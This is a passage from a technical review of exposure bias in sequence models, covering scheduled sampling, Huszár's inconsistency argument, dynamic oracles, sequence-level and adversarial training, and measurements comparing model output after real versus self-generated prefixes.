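In parsing, the model turns a sentence into a string of symbols that describes its grammatical tree. The F1 score combines how much of the correct tree the model finds with how much of its output is correct. Scheduled sampling raised F1 from 86.54 to 88.08, and from 87.0 to 88.68 when both the baseline and the scheduled sampling model used dropout. A model trained only on its own tokens often failed to write a valid tree. The training set had only 40,000 sentences, and Bengio and colleagues could not tell whether scheduled sampling had reduced overfitting or the mismatch between training and generation.

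Scheduled sampling had its largest effect in the speech experiment, and that effect also has the clearest explanation. The model had to label each frame, or short slice, of a recording with the sound being spoken.

| True labels kept, start to end of schedule | Errors after true labels | Errors after its own labels |
|---|---|---|
| 100% throughout | 15.0% | 46.0% |
| 90% to 50% | 19.8% | 42.0% |
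| 50% to 0% | 34.1% | 35.0% |
| 25% to 0% | 34.3% | 34.5% |
| 0% throughout | 34.6% | 35.8% |

The same label usually lasts for several frames, so a model that always sees the true previous label can do well by repeating it, much as the self-driving car learned to keep braking. When the model had to use its own labels, it relied on the sound instead. Bengio and colleagues say that the model in the last row effectively ignored its own earlier predictions. This worked well because the recording contained nearly everything the model needed, but a model that continues a story has no recording to rely on.

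### Huszár's objection in two symbols

Within months, Huszár argued that the objective itself pushes models toward ignoring the prefix. His argument uses sequences of just two symbols, $x_1$ and $x_2$. Let $P_1$ and $P_2$ be the frequencies of the first and second symbols in the data, let $P_{2|z}$ be the frequencies of the second symbol when the first is $z$, and let $Q$ denote the same quantities for the model.

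If the coin keeps the true first symbol, the loss is that of maximum likelihood, and the best prediction after $z$ is $P_{2|z}$. If the coin replaces it, the model sees a symbol $z$ that it drew itself, while the target is the second symbol of a training pair whose first symbol it never saw. The draw contains no information about that pair. Over many examples, the targets after $z$ therefore have the overall frequencies $P_2$, whatever $z$ is. Leaving out a constant that the model cannot change, the full objective is

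$$D = \mathrm{KL}(P_1 \| Q_1) + \epsilon\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim P_1}\!\left[\mathrm{KL}(P_{2|z}\|Q_{2|z})\right] + (1-\epsilon)\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim Q_1}\!\left[\mathrm{KL}(P_2\|Q_{2|z})\right]$$

Once the model has learned the right frequencies for the first symbol, the prediction that minimizes this sum is a blend:

$$Q_{2|z} = \epsilon\,P_{2|z} + (1-\epsilon)\,P_2$$

Suppose half of the training data is the sequence AA and the other half is BB. A good model would generate only these two sequences. With $\epsilon = 0$, the best prediction after A gives A and B equal probability, because half of all second symbols are A. The model's second symbol therefore doesn't depend on its first, and half of the sequences it generates are AB or BA.

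With $\epsilon = 0.5$, when the model sees A as the first symbol, half the time the A comes from the training pair and the target is A. The other half of the time the model sampled the A itself, and the training pair is equally likely to be AA or BB. The target is therefore B in a quarter of all cases, so a model that fits its training perfectly breaks the pattern in a quarter of its samples.

| True tokens kept ($\epsilon$) | Probability of A after A | Samples that break the pattern |
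|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 80% | 90% | 10% |
| 50% | 75% | 25% |
| 0% | 50% | 50% |

A training method is consistent if it finds the true distribution given unlimited data and a flexible enough model. Unlike teacher forcing, scheduled sampling is inconsistent for every $\epsilon$ below 1, so more data does not fix the problem. Huszár suggested that in the extreme case, a recurrent network would use its memory only to count positions and learn which symbols are common at each one. Such a network might well recover from mistakes, because its predictions would not depend on earlier symbols.

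*Professor Forcing* (2016) accepted the proof and proposed an alternative. A second network is trained to distinguish the model's internal states on true text from those on its own text, and the model is trained to make the two indistinguishable. *Differentiable Sampling with Flexible Reference Word Order for Neural Machine Translation* (2019) attributed part of the problem to matching the model's words with the reference by position.

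Huszár guessed that training had stopped before it converged and that the improvement in captioning was a coincidence, produced by early stopping, random restarts, the structure of the model and the schedule. One detail in the speech results fits this guess, which is that the models with sampling reached their best validation accuracy after about nine passes through the data and then got worse, while the baseline kept improving until about the fourteenth. Bengio and colleagues instead attributed this pattern to their training method, which did not adjust earlier choices in response to later losses.

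The formula also suggests a less accidental reason. Huszár's sequences have no input, but a captioner has an image and a parser has a sentence. If each AA or BB came with a picture showing which it was, the picture would determine the second symbol even after a wrong first one. $P_{2|z}$ and $P_2$ would then be the same for any given picture, and the distortion would vanish. Parsing is close to this case. The baseline's perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing between, was 1.1 in parsing and 7 in captioning. Open-ended writing is the opposite case, because the model has almost nothing but the prefix to predict from.

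### Two passes for a transformer

Scheduled sampling adds almost no training time for a recurrent network, because the network already reads its training text one token at a time. Bengio and colleagues saw no meaningful slowdown. A transformer's parallel training, however, needs the whole prefix in advance. With scheduled sampling, the prefix may include tokens that the model has to generate first, each of which depends on the tokens before it.

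Mihaylova and Martins (2019), in *Scheduled Sampling for Transformers*, replaced step-by-step generation with two passes. In the first, the model reads the true text and predicts a token at every position in parallel. Some of the true tokens are then replaced at random with these predictions. In the second pass, the same model reads the mixed text, and the loss compares its new predictions with the true tokens. Two passes take longer than one, but *Mixed Cross Entropy Loss for Neural Machine Translation* (2021) notes that they are still faster than step-by-step generation and that other researchers widely adopted the method.

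To gain this speed, the method predicts every replacement token from a true prefix, so the mixed text can contain several separate mistakes but never one caused by an earlier mistake. The text therefore contains no compounding errors, which were the original concern.

Mihaylova and Martins tested the scheme on translation, measured by BLEU. Inserting the model's most probable word cut the German–English score from 29.62 with teacher forcing to 20.57, and the Japanese–English score from 19.46 to 15.13. Inserting a weighted average of the candidate words' vectors worked better. The best version scored 29.58 for German, no better than teacher forcing, and 20.87 for Japanese. But a model never reads such averages when it generates text, so the Japanese gain probably did not come from practice with its own mistakes.

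Duckworth, Neelakantan and colleagues (2019), in *Parallel Scheduled Sampling*, allowed more than two passes. Each pass predicts all the tokens again from the mixture that the previous pass produced. They proved that if every token comes from the model and there are at least as many passes as tokens, the result has the same distribution as ordinary sampling. The first pass samples the first token correctly. The second pass keeps that token and samples the second token given the first, and each later pass adds one more token in the same way until the sequence is complete.

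In practice one pass was enough for most of the benefit. On a dialogue task with a model of about a million parameters, they measured these speeds and average scores:

| Training | Steps per second | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing | 47 | 14.11 |
| Step-by-step scheduled sampling, 25% own tokens | 0.13 | 14.35 |
| Parallel, one pass, 50% own tokens | 35 | 14.55 |
| Parallel, ten passes, 50% own tokens | 10 | 14.55 |
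| Parallel, one pass, 100% own tokens | 35 | 5.63 |

50,000 steps would take more than four days at 0.13 steps per second, compared with 24 minutes at 35 steps per second. The paper's claimed gain is 1.6 BLEU, but the best average in its results is 0.62 BLEU above teacher forcing.

The gains elsewhere were uneven. Scheduled sampling clearly improved generated images. In summarization, it helped a 60-million-parameter model, especially when the model took the most probable word at each step. With a 210-million-parameter model and beam search, which tracks several candidate texts at once, it lowered the ROUGE-L score (another measure of overlap) from 39.83 to 39.09. It did not improve translation either, scoring 28.57 BLEU against 28.74 for teacher forcing. Duckworth and colleagues suspected that translations were too short to benefit.

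Later variants changed how the probability of replacing a token is set. *Scheduled Sampling Based on Decoding Steps for Neural Machine Translation* (2021) bases it on the token's position in the output, and *Confidence-Aware Scheduled Sampling for Neural Machine Translation* (2021) bases it on the model's confidence. Both keep the two passes and the true token as the target, so Huszár's objection applies to them too.

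### Worse when the prefix is right

Huszár predicted that models would learn to ignore the prefix, but nobody tested this on real models until six years later. In *Improving Scheduled Sampling with Elastic Weight Consolidation for Neural Machine Translation*, Korakakis and Vlachos (2021) trained translation models by teacher forcing, then fine-tuned them with scheduled sampling. They traced each predicted word back through the network and divided the credit for it between the source sentence and the prefix, in shares that add up to one.

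The teacher-forced model relied less on the source and more on the prefix as its translation grew longer, even when the prefix was a random, unrelated sentence. The model trained with scheduled sampling relied more on the source. Korakakis and Vlachos took this to confirm Huszár's prediction, but they considered it an advantage in translation, where the prefix may be wrong and the source never changes.

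They then compared how well the models predict after their own prefixes and after the correct ones. These are BLEU scores for a transformer translating German into English:

| Training | After its own prefix | After the true prefix |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing | 34.08 | 35.96 |
| Scheduled sampling | 34.65 | 29.84 |
| Scheduled sampling with elastic weight consolidation | 35.19 | 33.17 |

Scheduled sampling gained half a point when the model continued from its own prefix, as it does in use, but lost six points when the prefix was correct. The same pattern appeared in Vietnamese–English translation and with an older recurrent model. A model that ignored the prefix would produce the same output in both conditions. This one still used the prefix, but it did worse with a correct prefix than with its own, which goes beyond what Huszár predicted. Korakakis and Vlachos call this catastrophic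 forgetting, the loss of an earlier skill while a network learns a new one.

Their remedy, elastic weight consolidation, adds a penalty to the loss:

$$\lambda \sum_j F_j\,(\theta_j - \theta_j^{*})^2$$

Here $\theta_j^{*}$ is the value of parameter $j$ before scheduled sampling began, $F_j$ estimates how much that parameter matters for predictions after true prefixes, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, which limits changes to the parameters that matter most. The penalty recovered more than half of the lost performance and also improved the score in normal use. Human ratings changed in the same direction, with the three models scoring 4.23, 4.35 and 4.41 on a five-point scale for how well 100 translations preserved the meaning. It seems that some of what scheduled sampling teaches is useful, and that models need to keep training on true prefixes while they learn it.

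### A trial on large language models

Cen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Training-Inference Gap in LLMs by Leveraging Self-Generated Tokens*, adapted the method to models with one billion and seven billion parameters. Large models train across many GPUs, and switching between writing and learning at every step leaves much of that hardware idle. Their version, Batch-Scheduled Sampling or BASH, separates the two activities:

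1. The model first goes through ordinary SFT.
2. Training pauses while the model writes a mixed version of each example answer. Each token has a 20% chance of being the model's own.
3. Training resumes on the sum of two losses, the ordinary SFT loss and the loss for predicting the true tokens after the mixed prefixes.
4. The improved model can then write a new set of mixed answers for another round.

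On a batch of 512 examples, BASH took about 5 seconds with the smaller model, compared with 21 seconds for the original step-by-step method. With the larger model, it took about seven and a half minutes, compared with more than an hour. The two methods performed equally well on summarization, the only task on which Cen and colleagues compared them.

| Task and measure | SFT | BASH |
|---|---|---|
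| Summaries of Reddit posts (1B): preferred to the human summary | 27.0% | 28.1% |
| General questions (7B): preferred to GPT-4's answer | 8.0% | 9.1% |
| GSM8K, school mathematics (7B): correct | 56.8% | 60.2% |
| MATH, competition mathematics (7B): correct | 13.1% | 14.6% |

BASH's gains are small except in school mathematics. NEFTune, a method that adds random noise to the input vectors, did not help on three of the four tasks and made almost no difference on the summaries. This result, which complements the 2015 test of random replacements, suggests that noise alone does not explain BASH's gains. Some of the benefit may still come from regularization, because BASH's performance fell less than SFT's when Cen and colleagues cut the summary data to a tenth. On general questions, continuing SFT did not do as well as BASH.

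The design limits the damage that Huszár described. In the AA and BB example, a 20% replacement rate would break the pattern in 10% of samples, and adding an equally weighted ordinary loss would halve that to 5%. When Cen and colleagues left out the ordinary loss, BASH's score on general questions fell from 9.1% to 8.1%, practically the same as SFT's. They attribute the drop to the bias that Huszár identified.

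The advantage also disappeared after the next stage of training, in which chat models usually learn from human or AI preferences. For this stage, Cen and colleagues used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. After DPO, the model that started from SFT scored 14.1% and the one that started from BASH scored 13.9%, a difference well within the margin of error. On this evidence, a developer who plans to run DPO would have little reason to run BASH first.

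### Fine-tuning and simulation, but not pre-training

Cen and colleagues wrote that scheduled sampling had not caught on for large language models because its drawbacks outweighed its benefits. No published pre-training run of such a model seems to have used it since. Even the one-pass parallel version slowed training by a quarter in the dialogue experiment, which would be a serious slowdown in pre-training. Huszár's objection is also strongest when no image or source sentence determines the next word, as is the case for most pre-training text.

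Scheduled sampling is still used in fine-tuning. In *Predicting Through Generation*, Kowsher, Prottasha and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama models to answer multiple-choice questions and predict numerical scores. They sometimes replaced the entire correct output with the model's own, and did so more often as training proceeded. This resembles the single coin flip per sequence that failed in 2015, but a pre-trained model does not start out writing nonsense. Their 7-billion-parameter model averaged 79.7% on eight question sets, against 76.6% for ordinary generation. The system also includes a new loss function and an extra component that converts tokens into answers, so these figures do not isolate the effect of scheduled sampling.

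Recent uses of scheduled sampling outside written text tend to be cautious about feeding the model its own output. *AURAL* (2026), a speech language model, runs one training pass on true inputs and another on its own predictions. The weight of the second loss rises from zero to one over the first 500 updates, while the first loss stays at full strength. In *Enhancing Resolution and Reliability with Attention Mechanisms in Nuclear Accident Surrogate Modeling* (2026), a transformer predicts how a reactor accident unfolds. Training replaces only the most recent physical state with the model's prediction, at most half the time, and the target is the true next state.

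*Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest pre-training method to scheduled sampling. It continues the pre-training of a Llama 2 model with 1.4 billion parameters on documents cut into 128-token chunks. Given the text before a chunk, the model writes several continuations. A stronger model compares these with the original chunk and an improved rewrite, and training moves the model toward the best candidate and away from the worst. The original and the rewrite usually win early in training, and the model's own continuations start to win later. Because the stronger model scores each continuation as a whole, the method avoids the flaw in the AA and BB example, where training paired one of the model's tokens with a target from an unrelated continuation. A judge preferred the resulting model's text to that of standard pre-training in up to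 86% of comparisons. The rewrites and the stronger model's standards for quality also contribute to this result, so it does not show how much the model gained from training on its own text.

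## What should a model be taught to write after a wrong prefix?

Scheduled sampling takes each target from the same position in the training text, even when the model's own tokens have changed the prefix. Suppose the training text is "she left early yesterday" and the model has written "she then". The model is trained to write "early" next, although "left" would repair the sentence. Ranzato and colleagues raised the same objection with the training text "I took a long walk". If the model has written "I took a walk", the next target is the fifth word of the training text, "walk", so the model learns to write "walk" twice.

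The right label is missing because a training text shows only what follows its own prefixes. Before large language models, researchers tried several substitutes for it:

| Method | Prefix | What the model learns from |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing | Training text | The next token of the training text |
| Scheduled sampling | Training text mixed with the model's tokens | The token at the same position in the training text |
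| Dynamic oracle | The model's own, sometimes mixed with training text | The token that leaves the best final output within reach |
| Sequence-level training | The model's own | A score for the complete output |
| Adversarial training | The model's own | A second network's judgment of whether the output looks real |

On-policy distillation, a later method, takes its labels from a stronger model.

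### Parsers that learn to limit the damage

Dynamic oracles come from dependency parsing, which links each word of a sentence to the word it depends on, called its head. In "He wrote her a letter", for example, "her" and "letter" both depend on "wrote". A transition-based parser reads from left to right and keeps unfinished words on a stack. At each step it can link the top word of the stack with the next word of the sentence, move the next word onto the stack, or remove the top word if it already has a head.

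Developers used to train such parsers with a static oracle, a program that turns the correct tree into one fixed sequence of actions. In *A Dynamic Oracle for Arc-Eager Dependency Parsing*, Goldberg and Nivre (2012) give an example in which the parser leaves that sequence by moving "her" onto the stack without linking it to "wrote". The parser can no longer make this link, and it can't remove "her" from the stack because "her" has no head. If the parser follows the static oracle from here, "her" stays on the stack and blocks "wrote" from the rest of the sentence, and the final tree lacks three of the six correct links.

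The best move is to link "her" to "letter", as if the phrase were "her letter". This link is also wrong, but it clears the stack, so the parser can then make all the remaining links and loses only one of the six. A correct label after a mistake may therefore be an action that does not appear in the correct analysis.

A dynamic oracle finds such actions by calculating what each one costs. Let $R(s)$ be the set of trees the parser can still reach from state $s$, $R(s,a)$ the set it can reach after action $a$, and $L(y, y^*)$ the number of links in the correct tree $y^*$ that are missing from tree $y$. The cost of the action is

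$$C(s,a) = \min_{y \in R(s,a)} L(y, y^*) \;-\; \min_{y \in R(s)} L(y, y^*)$$

Every action with zero cost is a correct label. Links that are already lost appear in both terms and cancel out, so linking "her" to "letter" has zero cost. In the parsing system that Goldberg and Nivre used, the program can compute the cost by counting the correct links that an action rules out, without searching through trees.

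From the third pass through the data, their parser followed its own choices 90% of the time, whether they were right or wrong. A control version could choose among several action sequences that all lead to the correct tree, but never practiced on mistakes. Averaged over ten languages, these are the shares of words that got the right head and the right type of link:

| Training | Correct links |
|---|---|
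| Static oracle | 74.3% |
| Dynamic oracle, correct paths only | 74.4% |
| Dynamic oracle, including the parser's mistakes | 75.8% |

Nearly all of the gain came from training the model to continue after mistakes, so this is one of the clearer demonstrations that such training can help, although the Hungarian and Turkish scores hardly changed.

Neural parsers created a new problem because they fit their training sentences so well that they seldom made mistakes on them. *Simple and Accurate Dependency Parsing Using Bidirectional LSTM Feature Representations* (2016) reports that this happened after a single pass through the data. To force errors, its parser took a wrong action a tenth of the time when that action's score was close to the correct one's. *Span-Based Constituency Parsing with a Structure-Label System and Provably Optimal Dynamic Oracles* (2016) found very little improvement when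 the parser always took its top-scoring action in training. Sampling actions from the model's probabilities, as *Training with Exploration Improves a Greedy Stack-LSTM Parser* (2016) also did, produced more realistic mistakes and better scores. Training on a model's own prefixes helps only if they contain the kinds of mistakes it will make on new text.

Someone also has to design a new oracle for each parsing system, so *Policy Gradient as a Proxy for Dynamic Oracles in Constituency Parsing* (2018) tests reinforcement learning as a substitute. *Dependency Parsing with Backtracking using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) trains a parser to go back and undo a mistake instead of continuing from it. A standard language model cannot do this because it can only add tokens.

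### Exact labels for speech recognition

For ordinary word sequences, an exact oracle exists if the measure of quality is edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one sequence into another. Sabour, Chan and Norouzi (2018), in *Optimal Completion Distillation for Sequence Learning*, used it to train speech recognizers. The model writes a transcript, and the program compares every prefix of it with every prefix of the reference. For "she then" the comparison looks like this:

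| Part of the reference | Edits between it and "she then" | Next word of the reference |
|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | 2 | she |
| she | 1 | left |
| she left | 1 | early |
| she left early | 2 | yesterday |
| she left early yesterday | 3 | (end) |

The smallest distance is 1, and no continuation can bring the final distance below it. To finish with exactly one edit, the model must continue from one of the two closest parts of the reference, so the correct labels are "left" and "early". The training target gives each a probability of one half.

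Edit distance rates "she then early yesterday" as highly as "she then left early yesterday" because each is one edit away from the reference. An oracle that finds the exact best continuation under its quality measure can therefore still teach a model bad English if that measure is flawed.

Optimal completion distillation clearly improves on scheduled sampling when the model has skipped a word. After "she early yesterday", only ending the sentence keeps the edit distance at 1, whereas scheduled sampling would teach the model to write a second "yesterday". Sabour and colleagues' main test used single characters as tokens, so under scheduled sampling one dropped letter could misalign every later label.

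In that test, on recordings of people reading from the *Wall Street Journal*, they compared several ways of training the same kind of model:

| Prefixes in training | Labels | Wrong characters | Wrong words |
|---|---|---|---|
| True text | Next character of the reference | 3.6% | 10.6% |
| Mixed, with a tuned schedule | Character at the same position | 3.6% | 10.2% |
| The model's own only | Character at the same position | 12.1% | 35.6% |
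| The model's own only | All optimal characters | 3.1% | 9.3% |

The models in the last two rows were both trained on their own prefixes throughout, but their character error rates differ by a factor of four. This is strong evidence that the missing label, and not only the unfamiliar prefix, limits scheduled sampling. The smaller improvement over teacher forcing is harder to interpret because training on optimal labels directly targets edit distance, the basis of the test score. The model might have improved even if exposure bias had done no harm.

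### Approximate labels for summaries and translations

Edit distance suits transcripts, which have one correct wording, but researchers usually score summaries with ROUGE and translations with BLEU. *Improving Autoregressive Training with Dynamic Oracles* (Yang, Visvanathan and colleagues, 2024) explains why an exact oracle is hard to compute for these two measures. Both combine counts of shared words and phrases over the whole text, and BLEU adds a penalty for short output. The value of the next word therefore depends on everything that follows it, so a simple table of prefixes can't give the best choice.

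Yang and colleagues approximate the oracle with beam search. Starting from the model's prefix, the search tries each word of the reference as the next word, keeps the few highest-scoring extensions, and repeats this for several words. The first word added in the best extension becomes the label. For named entity recognition, which marks the names of people, places and organizations, they design an exact oracle.

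| Task and measure | Teacher forcing | Scheduled sampling | DAgger with an oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names in news text (F1) | 91.50 | 92.72 | 93.08 |
| Names in tweets (F1) | 47.52 | 48.91 | 49.40 |
| News summaries (ROUGE-2) | 19.59 | 20.02 | 20.79 |
| Slovenian–English translation (BLEU) | 11.28 | 11.25 | 11.16 to 11.44 |

The better labels brought modest gains in the first three rows. For summaries, the difference from scheduled sampling was not quite significant ($p = 0.055$). In translation, all three methods did worse than the model they started from, which scored 11.67.

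The failure was partly due to timing, because Yang and colleagues began using the oracle in translation only after 167 passes of teacher forcing. The oracle's completions beat a plain copy of the rest of the reference by 2.98 BLEU after two passes, but by only 0.11 after 21. By then its labels were almost the same as those of scheduled sampling. The oracle also made training about six times slower than teacher forcing.

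BLEU may be too coarse a measure to guide repairs. In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, the model leaves out the word "the", and scheduled sampling then trains it to write a sentence containing "by by midnight". That sentence scores 36.9 BLEU, only slightly below the 37.7 for the oracle's version, which doesn't repeat "by".

### A score for the whole output

Sequence-level training needs no label for any single token. The model writes a complete output $x$, which receives a reward $r(x)$, such as its BLEU score. Training then tries to raise the expected reward. Since $\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$, its gradient is

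$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_\theta}[r(x)] = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_\theta}\left[r(x)\sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right]$$

This is the basis of REINFORCE, a standard algorithm in reinforcement learning. The reward needs no derivative, so any score will do. Ranzato and colleagues estimate the gradient from one sampled output and subtract a baseline $\bar r_t$, a prediction of the reward, to reduce the noise. If $o_t$ stands for the scores that the network turns into probabilities for token $t$, the gradient of the loss (the negative expected reward) is

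$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial o_t} = (r - \bar r_t)\,\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x_{<t}) - \mathbf{1}(x_t)\big)$$

where $\mathbf{1}(x_t)$ is 1 for the token the model chose and 0 for all others. Without the first factor, this would be the teacher-forcing gradient with the model's own token as the target. The first factor makes that token more likely if the output did better than expected and less likely if it did worse. Say the model gave "left" a probability of 0.3 and then chose it. With a reward of 0.8 and a baseline of 0.5, the update pushes the score for "left" up in proportion to $0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.21$. With a reward of 0.4, it pushes the score down in proportion to 0.07.

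A model that starts from random weights almost never writes anything worth rewarding, and Ranzato and colleagues could not get plain REINFORCE to converge. Their method, MIXER, begins with ordinary teacher forcing. It then keeps teacher forcing for all but the last two or three tokens of each sequence, which the model writes itself and learns from by REINFORCE. The self-written part grows by the same amount at each stage until it covers the whole sequence. MIXER did best on all three of their tasks when the models took the most probable word at each step:

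| Task and measure | Teacher forcing | Scheduled sampling | MIXER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines for news articles (ROUGE-2) | 13.0 | 12.2 | 16.2 |
| German–English translation (BLEU) | 17.7 | 20.1 | 20.7 |
| Image captions (BLEU) | 27.8 | 28.2 | 29.2 |

MIXER changes both the prefixes and the training objective, and its results on the headline task show how much the objective matters. When Ranzato and colleagues used ROUGE as the reward, the model's BLEU score was 5.8, below the 8.2 of teacher forcing. When they used BLEU as the reward, it was 9.3. Both versions were trained on their own prefixes, so that alone cannot explain the gains. But the version trained for BLEU also scored 15.1 on ROUGE, well above teacher forcing, which suggests that some of the improvement did not depend on the choice of measure.

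Minimum risk training compares several complete outputs for the same input. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2015) applied it to neural translation in *Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation*. For each source sentence, a model already trained by teacher forcing samples up to 100 translations, and the program adds the reference $y^*$ to this set $S$. Training then minimizes the expected loss over the set:

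$$\mathcal{R}(\theta) = \sum_{y \in S} Q(y)\,\Delta(y, y^*), \qquad Q(y) = \frac{p_\theta(y)^\alpha}{\sum_{y' \in S} p_\theta(y')^\alpha}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the negative BLEU score of one sentence, $p_\theta(y)$ is the model's probability for $y$ given the source, and $\alpha$ controls how strongly $Q$ favors likely translations. In Shen and colleagues' example, three translations have losses of −1.0, −0.5 and −0.3. If the model gives them probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the risk is −0.50. Shifting the probabilities to 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 lowers it to −0.83.

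Shen and colleagues report that minimum risk training significantly improved on maximum likelihood for three language pairs. But in the Slovenian test by Yang and colleagues, it lowered BLEU from 11.67 to 11.21, while MIXER raised it to 12.04.

In principle, both methods can teach a model to recover. If it sometimes writes "she then left early" and sometimes "she then early", the better sentence gets the higher score and becomes more likely. But the model can learn only repairs that it already writes sometimes, whereas an oracle can supply one that the model would never have written. The score also applies to the whole text, so training rewards a bad word in a good sentence along with the other words. Chat-model developers later used reinforcement learning with other rewards.

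### A second network as the judge

Adversarial training replaces the fixed score with the output of a second network, the discriminator. In Professor Forcing, the discriminator compares the model's internal states when it is teacher-forced with its states when it is free-running (continuing its own text). The method needs no target for any particular wrong prefix because it compares the model's behavior in general. This generality is also a limitation, since the behavior can look normal even when the next word is a poor repair.

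Text GANs (generative adversarial networks) show the discriminator the text itself. With $D(x)$ as its estimate of the probability that text $x$ is real, the two networks pursue opposite goals:

$$\min_\theta \max_D \;\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_\theta}[\log(1 - D(x))]$$

An image GAN can train its generator by passing the discriminator's gradient back through the pixels. Gradients can't pass through discrete text tokens in this way, so SeqGAN, an early text GAN, uses REINFORCE with the discriminator's output as the reward. To judge an unfinished sentence, SeqGAN completes it several times and scores each completion with the discriminator.

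*Language GANs Falling Short* (Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues, 2018) showed that many of these systems had been compared unfairly with models trained by maximum likelihood. The comparison measured the quality of the samples and ignored their diversity, so a model that repeated one good sentence forever would have scored very well. Many of the systems had appeared to write better by this measure, which had seemed to confirm that exposure bias was a serious problem.

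Any language model can trade diversity for quality through its temperature $\alpha$, by which a program divides the scores $o_t$ before turning them into probabilities. Halving the temperature from 1 to 0.5 turns probabilities of 90% and 10% into about 99% and 1%. Caccia and colleagues collected published results from an artificial task in which a known network had generated the training data. Researchers could therefore calculate how likely each model's samples were under that network. Lower numbers mean higher quality:

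| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| SeqGAN | 8.74 |
| LeakGAN, a later text GAN | 7.04 |
| Maximum likelihood, temperature 1 | 9.40 |
| Maximum likelihood, temperature 0.4 | 5.50 |
| Maximum likelihood, temperature 0.001 | 4.58 |

The last model writes nearly the same sequence every time, so its winning score shows the flaw in the test. For a fair comparison, Caccia and colleagues sampled from each model at many temperatures and compared quality at equal levels of diversity. On news text, the model trained with maximum likelihood beat every GAN at every level. Their own GAN, which combined improvements from several earlier ones, also lost, although they gave it six times as many tuning runs. They also saw diversity drop sharply as soon as adversarial training began, which may explain why earlier GANs had looked better.

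de Masson d'Autume, Rosca and colleagues, in *Training Language GANs from Scratch*, later dropped the teacher-forced first stage on which most text GANs relied. Their discriminator rewarded every token separately, and they used large batches to reduce the noise in the gradient. The resulting model, ScratchGAN, did about as well as maximum likelihood.

Caccia and colleagues concluded that exposure bias causes less trouble than GAN training does. Their results support this comparison and mean that better-looking GAN samples are no longer evidence that exposure bias does serious harm, but they do not show that the harm is small. A GAN is trained on its own prefixes, but it also learns from a noisy, unstable signal, which could do enough damage to hide a real benefit from training on those prefixes. ScratchGAN's tie with maximum likelihood could likewise mean either that exposure bias does little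 harm or that the noisy signal offset the benefit of reducing it.

Low temperature may work partly by reducing exposure bias. Caccia and colleagues note that a single odd token can make the rest of a sample incoherent, and a lower temperature makes odd tokens rarer. The model has fewer strange prefixes to continue, but it hasn't learned to continue them any better. Separating these effects would require an experiment that changes only the prefix and keeps the model and temperature fixed.

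## How much harm did exposure bias do in the models where it was measured?

If a model's own prefixes hurt its predictions, it should write better after real text than after its own, all else being equal. The studies that tested this, or something close to it, appeared between 2019 and 2022. They used translation systems and language models with fewer than a billion parameters, and none were chat assistants, so their figures do not describe current models.

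### Real text against the model's own text

He and colleagues released their prefix-swapping study in 2019 and published the final version, *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery*, in 2021. It keeps the main measurements, adds results for 100-token prefixes, and puts more emphasis on the model's ability to recover. The study mainly tested a 16-layer Transformer-XL, a transformer designed for long texts, trained by teacher forcing on about 50 million words of Wikipedia.

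The model received the first 20 tokens of a real article, followed by a prefix of 20 to 100 tokens that came either from real text or from the model itself. It then wrote 20 more tokens. He and colleagues compared the quality or diversity of these new tokens with a ratio they named EB-M:

$$\text{EB-M} = \frac{f(P_{M|D})}{f(P_{M|M})}$$

Here $P_{M|D}$ is the distribution of the model's output after real prefixes, $P_{M|M}$ is the distribution of its output after prefixes it generated itself, and $f$ is a score such as BLEU.

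EB-M does not check whether the new tokens fit the prefix. For that, He and colleagues defined EB-C, which looks only at the next token:

$$\text{EB-C} = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{s \sim P_M}\left[d\big(P_M(\cdot \mid s),\, P_D(\cdot \mid s)\big)\right]}{\mathbb{E}_{s \sim P_D}\left[d\big(P_M(\cdot \mid s),\, P_D(\cdot \mid s)\big)\right]}$$

The distance $d$ measures how far the model's next-token probabilities are from the true ones after prefix $s$. The numerator averages over prefixes the model writes and the denominator over real ones. *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation* defines exposure bias with the same kind of averages, but subtracts one from the other instead of dividing. Both of He and colleagues' ratios exceed 1 if the model does worse after its own text.

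Nobody knows the true next-token probabilities of Wikipedia text, so to measure EB-C, He and colleagues used those of a 16-layer model instead. They sampled a training set from that model and trained a 4-layer model on it. The smaller model was far from a perfect copy, with a perplexity of 84 on real Wikipedia text, against 24 for the larger one.

| Prefix | Measure | 20 tokens | 60 tokens | 100 tokens |
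|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own | EB-M, quality (BLEU) | 0.998 | 1.001 | 1.003 |
| Model's own | EB-M, diversity (backward BLEU) | 1.002 | 1.008 | 1.010 |
| Model's own | EB-C (Jensen–Shannon divergence) | 1.019 | 1.011 | 1.009 |
| Shuffled real text | EB-M, quality (BLEU) | 1.059 | 1.102 | 1.112 |
| Shuffled real text | EB-C (Jensen–Shannon divergence) | 1.885 | 1.886 | 1.926 |

Across all lengths and measures, the ratios for the model's own prefixes stayed between about 1.00 and 1.03. Only the diversity score rose with length, and it reached just 1%. The shuffled prefixes, which contain the right words in a random order, test whether the ratios can detect damage. They lowered the model's BLEU score by about 6% to 10% and nearly doubled its distance from the "true" probabilities. The second figure is less reliable because the 16-layer model that supplies those probabilities had never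 trained on shuffled text either, so its probabilities after such a prefix are no longer a reliable reference.

Raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk also noticed little difference. They scored 250 continuations of each kind from 0 to 5, first for quality, before seeing the text it continued, and then for consistency with that text.

| Prefix length | Quality after real text | Quality after model's text | Consistency with real text | Consistency with model's text |
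|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3.74 | 3.72 | 3.43 | 3.31 |
| 40 | 3.37 | 3.33 | 3.75 | 3.63 |
| 60 | 3.61 | 3.59 | 3.93 | 3.80 |

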